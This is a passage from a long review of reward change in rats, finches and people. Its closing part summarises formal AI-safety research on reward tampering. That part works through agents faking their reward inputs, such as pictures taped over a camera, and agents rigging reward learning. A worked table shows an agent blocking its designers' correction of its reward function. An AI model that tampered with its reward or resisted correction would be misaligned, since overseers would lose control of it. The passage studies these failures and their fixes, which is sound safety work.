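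### Two ways to crave salt

Salt appetite shows both a temporary change in reward and a lasting one. In 2013, Mike Robinson (not the Robinson who wrote with Berridge about addiction) and Kent Berridge published the experiment on salt-starved rats that Byrnes later discussed. One lever appeared just before a squirt of water far saltier than the sea, which the rats found disgusting, and another appeared before sugar water. The rats learned to avoid the salt lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium for the first time in their lives. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it as eagerly as the sugar lever, although they had never enjoyed the salt water and received none this time.

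Past rewards can't explain such a sudden change. But suppose the rat has learned to predict a salty taste from the lever with a strength of 0.9, and an innate rule multiplies that prediction by −1 when the body has enough sodium and by +1 when it doesn't. The lever's appeal then jumps from −0.9 to +0.9 as soon as the rat's sodium runs low. This is state dependence. Byrnes's Thought Assessors would produce it naturally, since one of them could learn to predict salt while the steering part determines whether salt is good.

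Byrnes also cites a salt effect that state dependence can't explain. Rats that have run low on sodium several times go on to eat more salt even when they have plenty. In the example above, each shortage might permanently add 0.2 to the multiplier, so after three shortages a well-supplied rat would have a multiplier of −0.4 instead of −1 and find the same salty water less unpleasant. The change affects only one number, which concerns only salt, and the same history should change it in the same direction in any rat. This makes it a much clearer example of a parameter change in the reward function than the winning streak.

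Brainstem circuits for fullness may also change with experience. Espitia-Bautista, García-Luna and colleagues (2026), in *Homeostatic and Hedonic Signals Differentially Regulate cFos Activation*, gave some rats chocolate milk with their chow for two weeks and housed half of the rats alone, which stresses them. After a two-day fast, the rats' history affected how many satiety cells in both the hypothalamus and the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay, responded to a meal. The response to chocolate milk was especially strong in stressed rats that were used to it. This is puzzling because these cells should make a rat stop eating, yet these rats tended to eat more. The researchers counted active cells after the rats had died, so they can't say whether the cells themselves had changed or only their inputs.

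### Tastes that become disgusting

Conditioned taste aversion is harder to fit into Byrnes's scheme. A rat that falls ill after drinking something sweet will avoid that taste and start gaping at it, as it would at something bitter. A rat that gets an electric shock after the drink also learns to avoid it but doesn't gape. The shocked rat seems to have learned that the drink is dangerous, which is a change in value. But if facial reactions measure liking, the taste itself has become unpleasant to the sick rat, which means illness has changed the reward.

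The range of possible results is also large. A rat that can distinguish 20 flavours, any of which might have made it ill, could end up with any of about a million (2²⁰) combinations of safe and disgusting flavours. Genes can encode the rule "loathe whatever you tasted before you fell ill", but not which tastes those will be. This is learned reward content, but its scope is narrow, because a rat doesn't come to gape in disgust at a lever or another rat.

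Byrnes guesses that the brainstem or hypothalamus stores these aversions, and says he would be surprised if the forebrain regions above them did. Rats whose brainstem is disconnected from the rest of the brain still swallow sweet things and reject bitter ones, but they don't learn new aversions, so the brainstem alone isn't enough. The hypothalamus, amygdala and cortex remain candidates. If the memory is in the cortex, Byrnes's anatomical account would still hold, and the rat would find the taste just as disgusting.

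### A song to live up to

Birdsong raises the same question with much richer content. A young zebra finch gets no food for singing a note like his tutor's, so the reward has to come from inside his brain.

In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons that connect to the circuit finches use to learn to sing. While a bird sang, a computer played a distorting sound over one syllable about half the time. The neurons fired less just after a distorted syllable and more when the syllable was left clean. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, a bird used to the interference expects 0.5, so the prediction error is +0.5 for a clean syllable and −0.5 for a distorted one. The burst after a clean syllable is especially informative because the bird had sung the syllable as usual, and it was better only relative to what he had come to expect.

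This is good evidence that dopamine signals how well a bird sang, but it doesn't show what standard the song is judged against, since a finch might have an innate dislike of distorted notes. Finches raised by foster parents of another species provide evidence that the standard is learned, because they copy much of the foster father's song. Finches learn some sounds more readily than others, but the range of songs they could learn is still enormous. If a song had only five syllables, each chosen from 20 possibilities, there would be 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different songs that a bird might find rewarding to sing.

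We could describe this as learned reward content or as a fixed rule, something like "reward yourself when what you hear matches the recording", applied to a learned memory. Both descriptions are accurate, but as with the gosling and the boots, calling the rule fixed doesn't help predict what the bird will find rewarding. The second description does help an experimenter decide where to intervene, because a changed memory and a damaged comparison would need different repairs.

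A young male zebra finch is already practising during much of the time when he can still memorize a song, and he hears himself more than any other singer. If his brain added everything he heard to his memory of the song he is learning, his own babbling would soon become the standard, and he could score perfectly without improving. This doesn't happen, so something must keep his early attempts out of the memory used to judge them. Zebra finches also mostly stop memorizing new songs after the first two or three months, so an adult has a standard that he learned from another bird but can no longer easily change.

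## Human studies of diet, life events, goals and medication

Unlike rats, people can say how much they enjoy something, work towards a goal just because someone asked them to, and take a drug to enjoy something less if they think they enjoy it too much. Human studies can therefore help answer questions that lever-pressing experiments can't, although people's reports are hard to interpret.

### Eight weeks of rich yoghurt

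Most research on diet and the human brain compares people who already eat differently, so it can't show whether the diet changed the brain or the brain led to the diet. *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing* (Edwin Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by randomly assigning healthy-weight volunteers to one of two yoghurts, which they ate twice a day for eight weeks on top of their normal meals. For 26 people the yoghurt was high in fat and sugar. The other 23 ate one with the same number of calories but little fat or sugar and more protein. Both groups gained a little weight, and the high-fat, high-sugar group gained no more than the other.

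Before and after the eight weeks, the volunteers tasted puddings with four levels of fat and rated how much they wanted and liked each. Compared with the other group, people who had eaten the rich yoghurt now wanted the fat-free pudding less. They also seemed to like it less, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers found no overall effect of diet on liking across the four puddings, and saw the drop only in a separate comparison they had planned for the fat-free one. The volunteers could still tell how fatty each pudding was. The rich-yoghurt group also wanted the fattiest pudding less, so they hadn't simply developed a taste for fat.

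The researchers also scanned the volunteers' brains while they saw a cue and then received a sip of milkshake. After eight weeks of rich yoghurt, the dopamine area of the midbrain responded more strongly to the cue. The insula, a part of the cortex that processes taste and signals from the body, responded more strongly to the milkshake.

This looks like the opposite of what Gazit Shimoni and colleagues found in the mice that lost interest in jelly. But those mice had fatty food all day. The volunteers had two portions a day, which is more like the schedule of Christoffel and colleagues' mice, who had fatty food for only an hour. Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues also cite mice that valued ordinary chow less after a high-fat diet, even when short of food. If jelly counts as plain food to an animal used to 60 percent fat, all these results could be consistent with rich food making plainer food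 less attractive. They conflict on whether the rich food itself becomes more or less attractive.

It is doubtful that the yoghurt changed the volunteers' reward function. A stronger response to a cue could come from a higher learned value, since two months of rich snacks might teach people to expect more from creamy foods. The response to the milkshake is harder to explain this way, but the researchers suggest it may partly reflect how strongly the taste stood out.

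They also found a change in a task that involved no food or rewards. Volunteers heard a high or low tone and had to predict whether a face or a house would appear next, while the link between tones and pictures kept changing. After the rich yoghurt, activity in the ventral striatum and several other areas tracked prediction errors more strongly. If the brain amplifies all its prediction errors, a person could learn faster from the same rewards. That would be a change in the learning machinery, possibly with no change in the reward function.

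By contrast, a shorter experiment found an effect that looks more like a temporary state than a durable parameter change. In *A short-term, high-caloric diet has prolonged effects on brain insulin action*, healthy-weight men added sweet and fatty snacks to their regular diet. In a learning task, they became less sensitive to rewards and more sensitive to punishments, but this was back to normal a week after they returned to their usual food. Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues tested their volunteers only before and at the end of the eight weeks, so we don't know how long the effects of the yoghurt lasted.

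A change in what people compare the pudding with could also explain the ratings. Someone who eats rich yoghurt twice a day may rate a fat-free pudding lower because they compare it with the yoghurt, even if they find the pudding as pleasant as ever. Research on happiness has the same problem on a much larger scale.

### Lottery winners and people who lose their jobs

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of pleasure or displeasure after a lasting change in circumstances. The most famous evidence for it comes from *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), for which Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 people who hadn't won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Present happiness, which participants rated from 0 to 5, averaged 4.00 for the winners, 3.82 for the comparison group and 2.96 for the paralysed group. The winners also reported less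 pleasure than the comparison group from everyday activities (3.33 against 3.82).

The paralysed group was clearly less happy than the others, so the study does not show that everyone returns to the same level of happiness, although people often retell it as proof of that. The samples were also too small to show that winning made no difference. If individual answers typically varied by about one point, the difference between two groups of 22 would have a standard error of about 0.3, and the observed gap of 0.18 would be compatible with anything from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 0.8.

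Brickman and colleagues also had no ratings from before the win or the accident, but they did ask people to recall how happy they had been. The paralysed group rated their past happiness at 4.41, compared with 3.32 in the comparison group. The paralysed group probably hadn't been unusually happy before their accidents, so the accidents seem likely to have changed how they saw their earlier lives.

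According to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, researchers long believed that people adapt quickly and completely to any change in circumstances. This belief lasted until a series of longitudinal studies in the 2000s. In these studies, researchers question the same people repeatedly, so they have a record of how satisfied someone was before losing a job or a spouse.

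In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, Richard Lucas and colleagues used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people in Germany. People's life satisfaction dropped sharply when they lost their jobs and then moved back towards its earlier level, but on average it didn't fully recover, even after they found new work. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to losing another job, whereas something like drug tolerance should have made the second loss hurt less.

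People adapt even less to disability. In a separate 2007 analysis, Lucas followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Their satisfaction fell and then hardly recovered. His review, *Adaptation and the set-point model of subjective well-being* (2007), also links divorce and the death of a spouse to lasting changes.

The best evidence on lottery winners now comes from Sweden. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, 2020) surveyed more than 3,000 lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. It compared players who had had the same chance of winning, so luck alone decided who got the money. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health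 were significantly smaller.

Happiness researchers use "set point" to mean the level of satisfaction a person tends to return to. They don't need to assume that anything in the brain keeps satisfaction there. So when Lucas and colleagues write that unemployment alters the set point, they are claiming much less than Keramati and colleagues, who propose a raised set point for cocaine.

### What a survey answer measures

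Suppose a woman rates her life at 7 out of 10. She then loses the use of her legs and rates it at 4, but three years later she rates it at 6. We can write her answer as

answer = c + r − m

where r is how rewarding her days are, m is the standard she compares them with, and c is how generously she uses the scale. Before the accident, c is 5, r is 6 and m is 4, which gives 7. Just after it, r falls to 3 and the answer is 4.

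| What changes over the next three years | c | r | m | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her days become more rewarding | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| She compares herself with her months in hospital | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| She takes 10 to mean the best life possible in a wheelchair | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A survey records only the 6. Even if r rose, her reward function may not have changed, since she may have found better ways to spend her time. And if the standard moved, whether that counts as a changed reward depends on how her brain uses the standard. In Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan's simulations, for example, the reward itself includes a comparison with an aspiration level.

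Adaptation could also occur with all three numbers fixed. If people's moods follow prediction errors, a lottery winner's delight will fade once the money is no longer a surprise, just as the rat's prediction errors faded as it came to expect sugar water. A warm house and a good dinner would still be as rewarding as in the first week. So even complete adaptation would be consistent with a fixed reward function.

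Incomplete adaptation is just as ambiguous. People who have found new work may be less satisfied than before because the new job is worse, or because they now expect to lose it. When people rate their life satisfaction, they judge their life as a whole, probably including their prospects. If so, their answer is closer to a learned value than to a reward. This might explain why the Swedish winners' satisfaction rose more than their happiness, since a large sum of money improves people's prospects more than their day-to-day experience.

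Researchers can partly separate these explanations by asking people to rate an invented character's life as well as their own. If the woman rates the same character's life higher than she did before the accident, she has probably changed how she uses the scale. Observing people's choices also helps, because a choice between two evenings doesn't depend on what anyone means by a rating of 7. But choices reflect learned values as well as rewards, so they are limited as evidence in the same way as in rat studies.

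### Working for coloured shapes

In 2022, Samuel McDougle and colleagues reported that people can learn from pictures that almost no one values, such as an abstract swirl, as if they were rewards, provided someone has told them which picture is the goal. Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, investigated the demands this places on the learner.

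Participants saw six images, one at a time, and learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each. In some rounds, the right key produced a "+1" and a wrong one a "+0". In other rounds, participants first saw two abstract pictures, one labelled as the goal and the other as the nongoal, and the right key brought up the goal picture. Participants learned in both kinds of round, but they learned better with points, even when the goal picture stayed the same throughout.

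In the first experiment, with 54 participants, learning got worse as the number of different goal pairs in a round rose from one to four. Participants apparently kept all the pairs in mind, even though only one mattered on any trial. Molinaro and Collins attribute this to working memory, the small store people use to hold a phone number while dialling it. The goals take up space that a learner could otherwise use to work out the keys.

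The second experiment replaced the swirls with eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. Four of the eight were goals. In the easy rounds, a single feature, such as being filled in, identified the goals. In the hard rounds, participants had to consider all three features. Only 6 of the 70 possible sets of four goals follow a one-feature rule. The 51 participants chose the right key about 8 percentage points more often in the easy rounds, although the individual goals appeared equally often in both. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people compress a set of goals into a simple rule, which they can store in long-term memory and apply without effort.

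We can interpret such goals as inputs to a fixed reward function. In the formula r = R(s, h; θ), the current goal would be part of the inner state h, and the rule would be something like "reward an outcome that matches the goal". The goal would work like a finch's memory of its tutor's song, except that a person can replace a goal within seconds. Such a fixed rule could make almost any outcome rewarding.

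Alternatively, the value function alone could explain the learning. In that case, the goal picture has a reward of 0 but signals something the person already cares about, such as being right or pleasing the experimenter. The picture's value then reinforces pressing the correct key, just as the light's value could teach a rat to press a lever.

Some of the evidence counts against the simplest version of this second account, in which a picture builds up value through repeated pairings. In one experiment, people learned even though the goal pictures changed on every trial. In others, participants who saw the same goals more often did no better, and they did worse when a picture was sometimes the goal and sometimes the nongoal. These experiments rule out a value that people learn slowly, but people could still work one out from the instructions, by inferring that a picture labelled "goal" means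 a correct answer.

The participants were students who received course credit for taking part, so the credit doesn't explain why they tried to get the right picture. They presumably liked being right. If being right is rewarding in itself, the two accounts are hard to tell apart, because a picture that matches the goal also signals to the participant that they were right.

As with the rat's light, it would help to test whether participants still pursue the filled-in shapes when nothing follows them any more. After an hour of pursuing these shapes, participants could start a new task with no stated goal, and the experimenter could measure how long they go on pressing keys that produce them. Molinaro and Collins report that when goals stayed the same, participants who had been indifferent at first came to prefer the goal pictures to the nongoal ones, but a learned value would produce this preference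 too.

It is also unclear whether a goal picture is a weaker reward than a point or is harder to learn from. Molinaro and Collins's best-fitting models use different learning rates for different kinds of round. But a reward of 0.5 learned at a rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1 learned at a rate of 0.25 both raise a value from 0 to 0.25 on the first trial. The values differ only on later trials, as the first levels off at 0.5 and the second continues towards 1.

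Compression could also change what a person is pursuing. Someone who wants to be healthy may buy a step counter, find steps easier to track than health, and end up walking on a sore knee to raise the count. Molinaro and Collins connect their theory with what philosophers call value capture, in which a simple measure displaces the richer values it was supposed to represent. They haven't tested this, because the simple rules in their experiments identified the goals perfectly.

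### Taking a drug to enjoy something less

When people adopt goals that conflict with what they enjoy, some reduce the enjoyment. Drinking alcohol releases some of the brain's own opioids. Naltrexone, an approved drug for alcohol use disorder, blocks the brain's opioid receptors and so interferes with the machinery that produces the pleasure of drinking, which can take away part of that pleasure. An older drug, disulfiram, adds a punishment by making people ill when they drink, but does not reduce the pleasure itself.

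A person who starts taking naltrexone may go on craving alcohol for a while, because the learned value of drinking still reflects the reward it brought before the drug. Suppose a drink used to bring a reward of 1 and now brings 0.4. If each drink closes half the gap between the learned value and the new reward, the learned value falls from 1 to 0.7 after one drink, 0.55 after two and about 0.48 after three. In this simple model, someone who takes the pill but never drinks has no new experience to learn from, so the craving does not change.

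Approved drugs for alcohol use disorder, including naltrexone, generally have small effects in trials, according to *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. For nine weeks, half of the 48 participants received a weekly low-dose injection of semaglutide and half received a placebo.

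The researchers excluded anyone who was seeking treatment or trying to drink less. This makes it easier to separate the drug's effect from the effect of determination, but it also means the participants weren't deliberately changing their own desire for alcohol.

Before and near the end of treatment, participants came to a laboratory that served their favourite drinks. They could earn money by delaying drinking for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink freely. Semaglutide reduced how much they drank, with a medium to large effect, although this result comes from only the 25 people with complete data. Outside the laboratory, the semaglutide group reported weaker cravings and drank less on drinking days. Compared with placebo, semaglutide didn't reduce the number of drinking days or significantly reduce the average amount people drank across all days.

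*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a better example of deliberate change. Its 108 patients had obesity and had sought treatment for their drinking. All received cognitive behavioural therapy, and half also received semaglutide, at a much higher dose, for 26 weeks. The share of days on which they drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26.4 with placebo. Someone who started by drinking heavily on 20 days in 30 would drop to about 8 with the drug and 12 without it. NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) gives the number needed to treat as 4.3, meaning one extra patient benefits for every four or five who take the drug. The figure is 7 or more for drugs already approved for alcohol use disorder.

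How semaglutide does this is less clear. Hendershot and colleagues suggest that it may make people feel sooner that they have had enough, which would fit their finding that people drank less but just as often. If so, the drug imitates the effect of a meal, and the change is only state dependence. The weaker cravings suggest that the drug also affects wanting.

Brain scans of people taking exenatide, an older drug of the same type, suggest that a weaker response to cues isn't enough to reduce drinking. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that exenatide reduced the response to alcohol cues in the ventral striatum, but Hendershot and colleagues point out that it didn't reduce the patients' drinking overall. The trial may have missed a real effect, since only 58 of its 127 patients completed it, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder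 (AUD)*.

A drug that reduces interest in food and alcohol might be dulling all pleasures, which would be rescaling. Among the 13 smokers in Hendershot and colleagues' trial, those on semaglutide cut down on cigarettes more than those on placebo, which provides some support for a broad effect. But depression scores didn't change, and we might expect them to rise if everything had become less enjoyable. Because the trial had so few people and used such low doses, the unchanged scores are only weak evidence against rescaling.

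Someone who takes such a drug on purpose may be trying to get less reward. Suppose a man gets a reward of 5 from an evening of drinking and 3 from an evening with his children, so he drinks. If a pill reduces the reward from drinking to 2, he will spend the evening with his children and get 3. He has altered the source of his reward and now gets 2 units less per evening. If he only wanted a larger reward that evening, he would not take the pill.

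He may still get more reward over a longer period. If drinking lowers his reward by 4 units the next day, through headaches and quarrels, and γ is 0.9, an evening of drinking is worth 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4, compared with 3 for an evening with his children. A man who knows this in the morning but can't resist in the evening could take the pill to get more total reward. To show that a goal had overridden reward, a researcher would have to find people who take the drug even though they expect it to make their lives permanently duller. Participants in the two semaglutide trials weren't asked about this.

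On either account, learning leads the man to alter his reward machinery. No innate drive could refer to opioid receptors or to being a sober father, so he has to learn about both. He then uses what he has learned to change how his brain responds to a drink. His hypothalamus needn't have learned anything, because the medication produces the change.

Hendershot and colleagues report that less than 2 percent of Americans with alcohol use disorder take medication for it. Among the reasons they mention are stigma, a shortage of approved drugs and the fact that many people haven't heard of them. Some drinkers presumably also don't want to enjoy drinking less. Those who do can still change their minds and skip a daily pill on the morning of a party. Naltrexone also comes as an injection, which commits them for about four weeks.

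## Formal results on agents that can alter their reward function

An AI agent that could rewrite the program issuing its rewards could judge a rewrite by its current reward function or by the one it would have afterwards. A man considering a pill to reduce his enjoyment of alcohol has the same choice, but an AI agent's designer can make that choice in advance. Much of the formal work on such agents is about what follows from each choice.

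### What counts as tampering

The standard definitions come from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They distinguish the intended reward function, which captures the task the designers have in mind, from the implemented one, the program that issues the rewards. To keep the two aligned, the designers rely on conditions such as the agent not altering the program's code or corrupting the feedback used to train the program. An agent tampers with its reward function when it influences the program by breaking one of these conditions. By this definition, an agent that lets a designer rewrite the program is not tampering, but one that hides from a designer who is coming to correct the program is, even though the program stays the same.

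An agent can also tamper with the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Everitt and colleagues define this as changing the relationship between the facts that matter and the information the reward function receives, in ways the designers did not allow for. Under this definition, a robot that tapes a picture over its camera lens is tampering, but one that turns its head is not, because the designers expected head movements to change what the camera shows.

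Reward hacking doesn't count as tampering if it leaves the reward program and its inputs intact. For example, if a cleaning robot is rewarded for each piece of rubbish it bins, and it tips the bin out so that it can start again, the designers wrote a bad reward function. Whether a behaviour counts as tampering depends on what the designers were relying on, so it can't be determined from the mathematics of the robot's environment alone.

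### Tracing the routes to reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse these problems with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

In a causal diagram of a cleaning robot, one chain of arrows runs from the robot's action to the state of the room and then to the reward. If the robot can also alter its reward program, a second chain runs from its action to the program and then to the reward. The designers want the robot to earn reward only by changing the state of the room. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a chain from one of its decisions to a reward, so a designer can remove the reason to tamper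 with the program by breaking the second chain.

The method can rule out a motive but can't show that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For example, if the program already gives the maximum reward in every situation, the agent gains nothing by changing it.

### Ten steps of work

Suppose an agent has ten steps left. Honest work pays 1 a step under its present reward function. It could instead spend one step changing the function, after which some other, useless activity would pay 10 a step. There are two ways to add up the rewards of a plan:

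rewards as issued: Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)

rewards by the present function: Σ R(sₜ; θ₀)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, θₜ denotes the reward function's settings at that step, and θ₀ denotes its current settings. An agent that counts rewards as issued expects 9 × 10 = 90 from the change and 10 from honest work, so it makes the change. An agent that scores the future by its present function gives no value to those nine steps of activity, so it expects 0 from the change and 10 from honest work, and it keeps working.

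*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a general proof of the first half of this comparison. If one action fixes every later reward at a level higher than any the agent could earn legitimately, an agent that maximizes total reward will choose it. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from its assumptions. It leaves open how often a real system would have such an action available, or would try to maximize its total reward at all.

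An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), proves that an agent will not modify its utility function (the function it is trying to maximize) if it rates possible changes to itself by its present utility function and makes only those that are strict improvements. This agrees with earlier conclusions by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who studied programs able to rewrite any part of their own code, and by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that AI agents would try to protect their goals.

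Evaluating plans with the current reward function also stops the hungry animal in the homeostatic model from getting reward by lowering its set point instead of eating. That plan yields no reward because the animal remains just as hungry relative to its current set point. Treating the set point as part of the state doesn't prevent this strategy unless someone also specifies which value of the set point to use when evaluating plans.

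### Foreseeing the change or ignoring it

An agent that plans using its current reward function still has to predict what it will do after that function changes. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of this agent. A "TI-considering" agent predicts that its later self will follow the new function, while a "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would keep following the current one. TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency to abandon one's own earlier plans. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* had already drawn a similar distinction in 2016, between "realistic" and "ignorant" agents, and used "hedonistic" for agents that judge a change by the new function.

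The difference matters most when the designers want to correct the reward function. Suppose they plan to replace it after four steps with one that gives a reward of 1 per step for a different job, and the agent can use its first step to make the replacement impossible.

| Plan | Rewards as issued | Present function, foreseeing the change | Present function, ignoring the change |
|---|---|---|---|
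| Work for ten steps | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Change the function so that it pays 10 a step | 90 | 0 | 9 |
| Let the designers change the function after four steps | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Spend one step stopping the designers, then work | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The foreseeing agent won't corrupt its own reward function, but it stops the designers from making their correction, because it expects a reward of only 4 if they succeed and 9 if they fail. The ignoring agent lets them go ahead because it imagines ten steps of honest work either way, so resisting would only waste a step. The agent that counts rewards as issued also lets them go ahead, but only because the new job gives as much reward as the old one. If the new job gave 0.5 a step, the agent would expect 4 + 3 = 7 from the correction and would resist.

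Ignoring changes to the reward function also has drawbacks. The ignoring agent rates refusing the corrupting change at 10 and accepting it at 9, and the difference is only the step it would waste. If the switch that corrupts the function lay on its usual route to work, this agent would walk over it because it sees no harm in doing so, while the foreseeing agent would take a detour. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. An agent that ignores changes may also undo its own work, for instance by carrying rocks into a room in the morning and out again in the afternoon.

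Their example is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially favours rocks. A user standing on one square will correct the function if the agent passes, and two other squares let the agent switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes the rewards it is actually issued sets both to +1 and collects everything. The foreseeing agent avoids the user and the switches and gathers rocks. The ignoring agent does not avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function and it gathers diamonds.

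In both versions, these results require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also reward states of the world, not its own future settings. For the foreseeing agent, changes to the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

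Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA may anticipate changes to the reward function, while Q-learning may ignore them. Both are common learning algorithms, but SARSA learns from the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning learns from the best action available.

### A working version

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, made ordinary learning agents plan using their current values. When a reward differs from what the agent's reward model predicts, the agent treats the experience as one that might change its values for the worse. It trains one copy of itself for a while with the experience and another without it, then scores the behaviour of both by its current estimates. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it does at least as well.

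In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch raises the reward for rocks from −1 to +10. An ordinary agent that finds the switch ends up collecting rocks. The safeguarded agent compares a future version of itself that pushes rocks with one that pushes diamonds, rates the second higher by its current estimates, and discards the experience. Across four grid tasks and three simulated robots, the safeguarded agents never saw the true reward but did about as well at the intended task as agents trained on it.

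Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimate of a policy's true worth is never off by more than ε (epsilon), it will reject any experience that would lower its true performance by more than 2ε. With ε = 3, for example, it might score a policy worth 10 at 13 and one worth 15 at 12, and so choose the wrong one. It couldn't make this mistake with policies worth 10 and 17, because the first would score at most 13 and the second at least 14.

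Nothing guarantees that ε will be small, though. The agent needs some early experience without any hacking, or it can't tell progress from cheating. Random movements were enough for the robots, because they almost never triggered the hack. The grids required a safe copy of each task with the hack removed, which a designer can build only after noticing the hack. If the early reward function is wrong, the safeguard may also preserve the error.

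### When the inputs are fake

An agent that plans using its present reward function may still tamper with that function's inputs, because the function will reward a convincing fake. In another version of the grid, the agent and its reward function share a camera that shows only four squares at a time. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens, and it earns the most reward by covering all four squares with them and walking to the goal area. Sharing a camera discourages this a little, since an agent that fakes its view can no longer see where it is going. If the reward function has its own camera, that deterrent disappears.

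One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, so that it can depend on whether the agent stuck the pictures on. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably gets the task done, because the function can reward only that way of acting. But to write such a function, a designer would have to know exactly what the agent should do, and could then program that behavior directly.

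Bill Hibbard made a more practical proposal, which is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures still needs to predict what it would see if it took them off, so it has reason to keep track of where the diamonds really are. The reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1) means "probably a diamond", and further training reverses the order in which the agent stores them. The reward function would now reward the opposite outcome, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to stop itself from learning.

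### Learning processes that an agent can rig

All these agents start with a reward function and either keep it or change it. Many AI systems instead learn what to value from people while they operate, so their reward function is supposed to change. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when such an agent can steer its learning towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

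Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it will learn on average, and unriggable otherwise. Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. A banker's rewards are easy to earn and come to 10, while a doctor's come to 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

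They also define a stricter standard, under which a process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world, not the agent's actions, determine the right reward function. If the parents always agree, for instance, asking either one only reveals what was already true. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the child expects the same mixture whomever it asks, but its choice of parent still affects the result.

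An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is meant to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions. It still has an even chance of getting either one, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

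Riggable processes can produce behaviour that is bad by every standard the agent might adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child would then do better to ask the father whether it becomes a banker or a doctor. It still asks the mother, because it expects a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process would produce such behaviour under some reassignment of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process ever would.

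An agent can also avoid learning its reward function. In a simulation on a small grid, both parents would say "doctor" if asked which career the agent should pursue, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent gave equal weight to the careers of doctor and banker, so it went straight for the banker's money, which it valued at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It knew that asking would teach it the doctor's reward function, and by that function it earned −0.1. An agent with a repaired learning process went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

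The repair is to define the agent's goal using a counterfactual. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function a person puts in an envelope an hour from now will try to write the function itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead maximize the function that person would have written had the agent never been switched on. Everitt and colleagues describe a related approach, in which the agent treats people's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward function. The agent then has no reason to distort the evidence, but it may seek more of it, and might do so by questioning people against their wishes. The designers must also specify in advance how feedback relates to what people really want.

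Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants to rule out rigging therefore has to get a great deal right beforehand, and the agent may then disregard a genuine correction because nobody would have made it in the counterfactual world. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores the possibility that people will change the learning process itself. The agent would then have no reason to resist such a change.

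### People whose preferences an AI can shift

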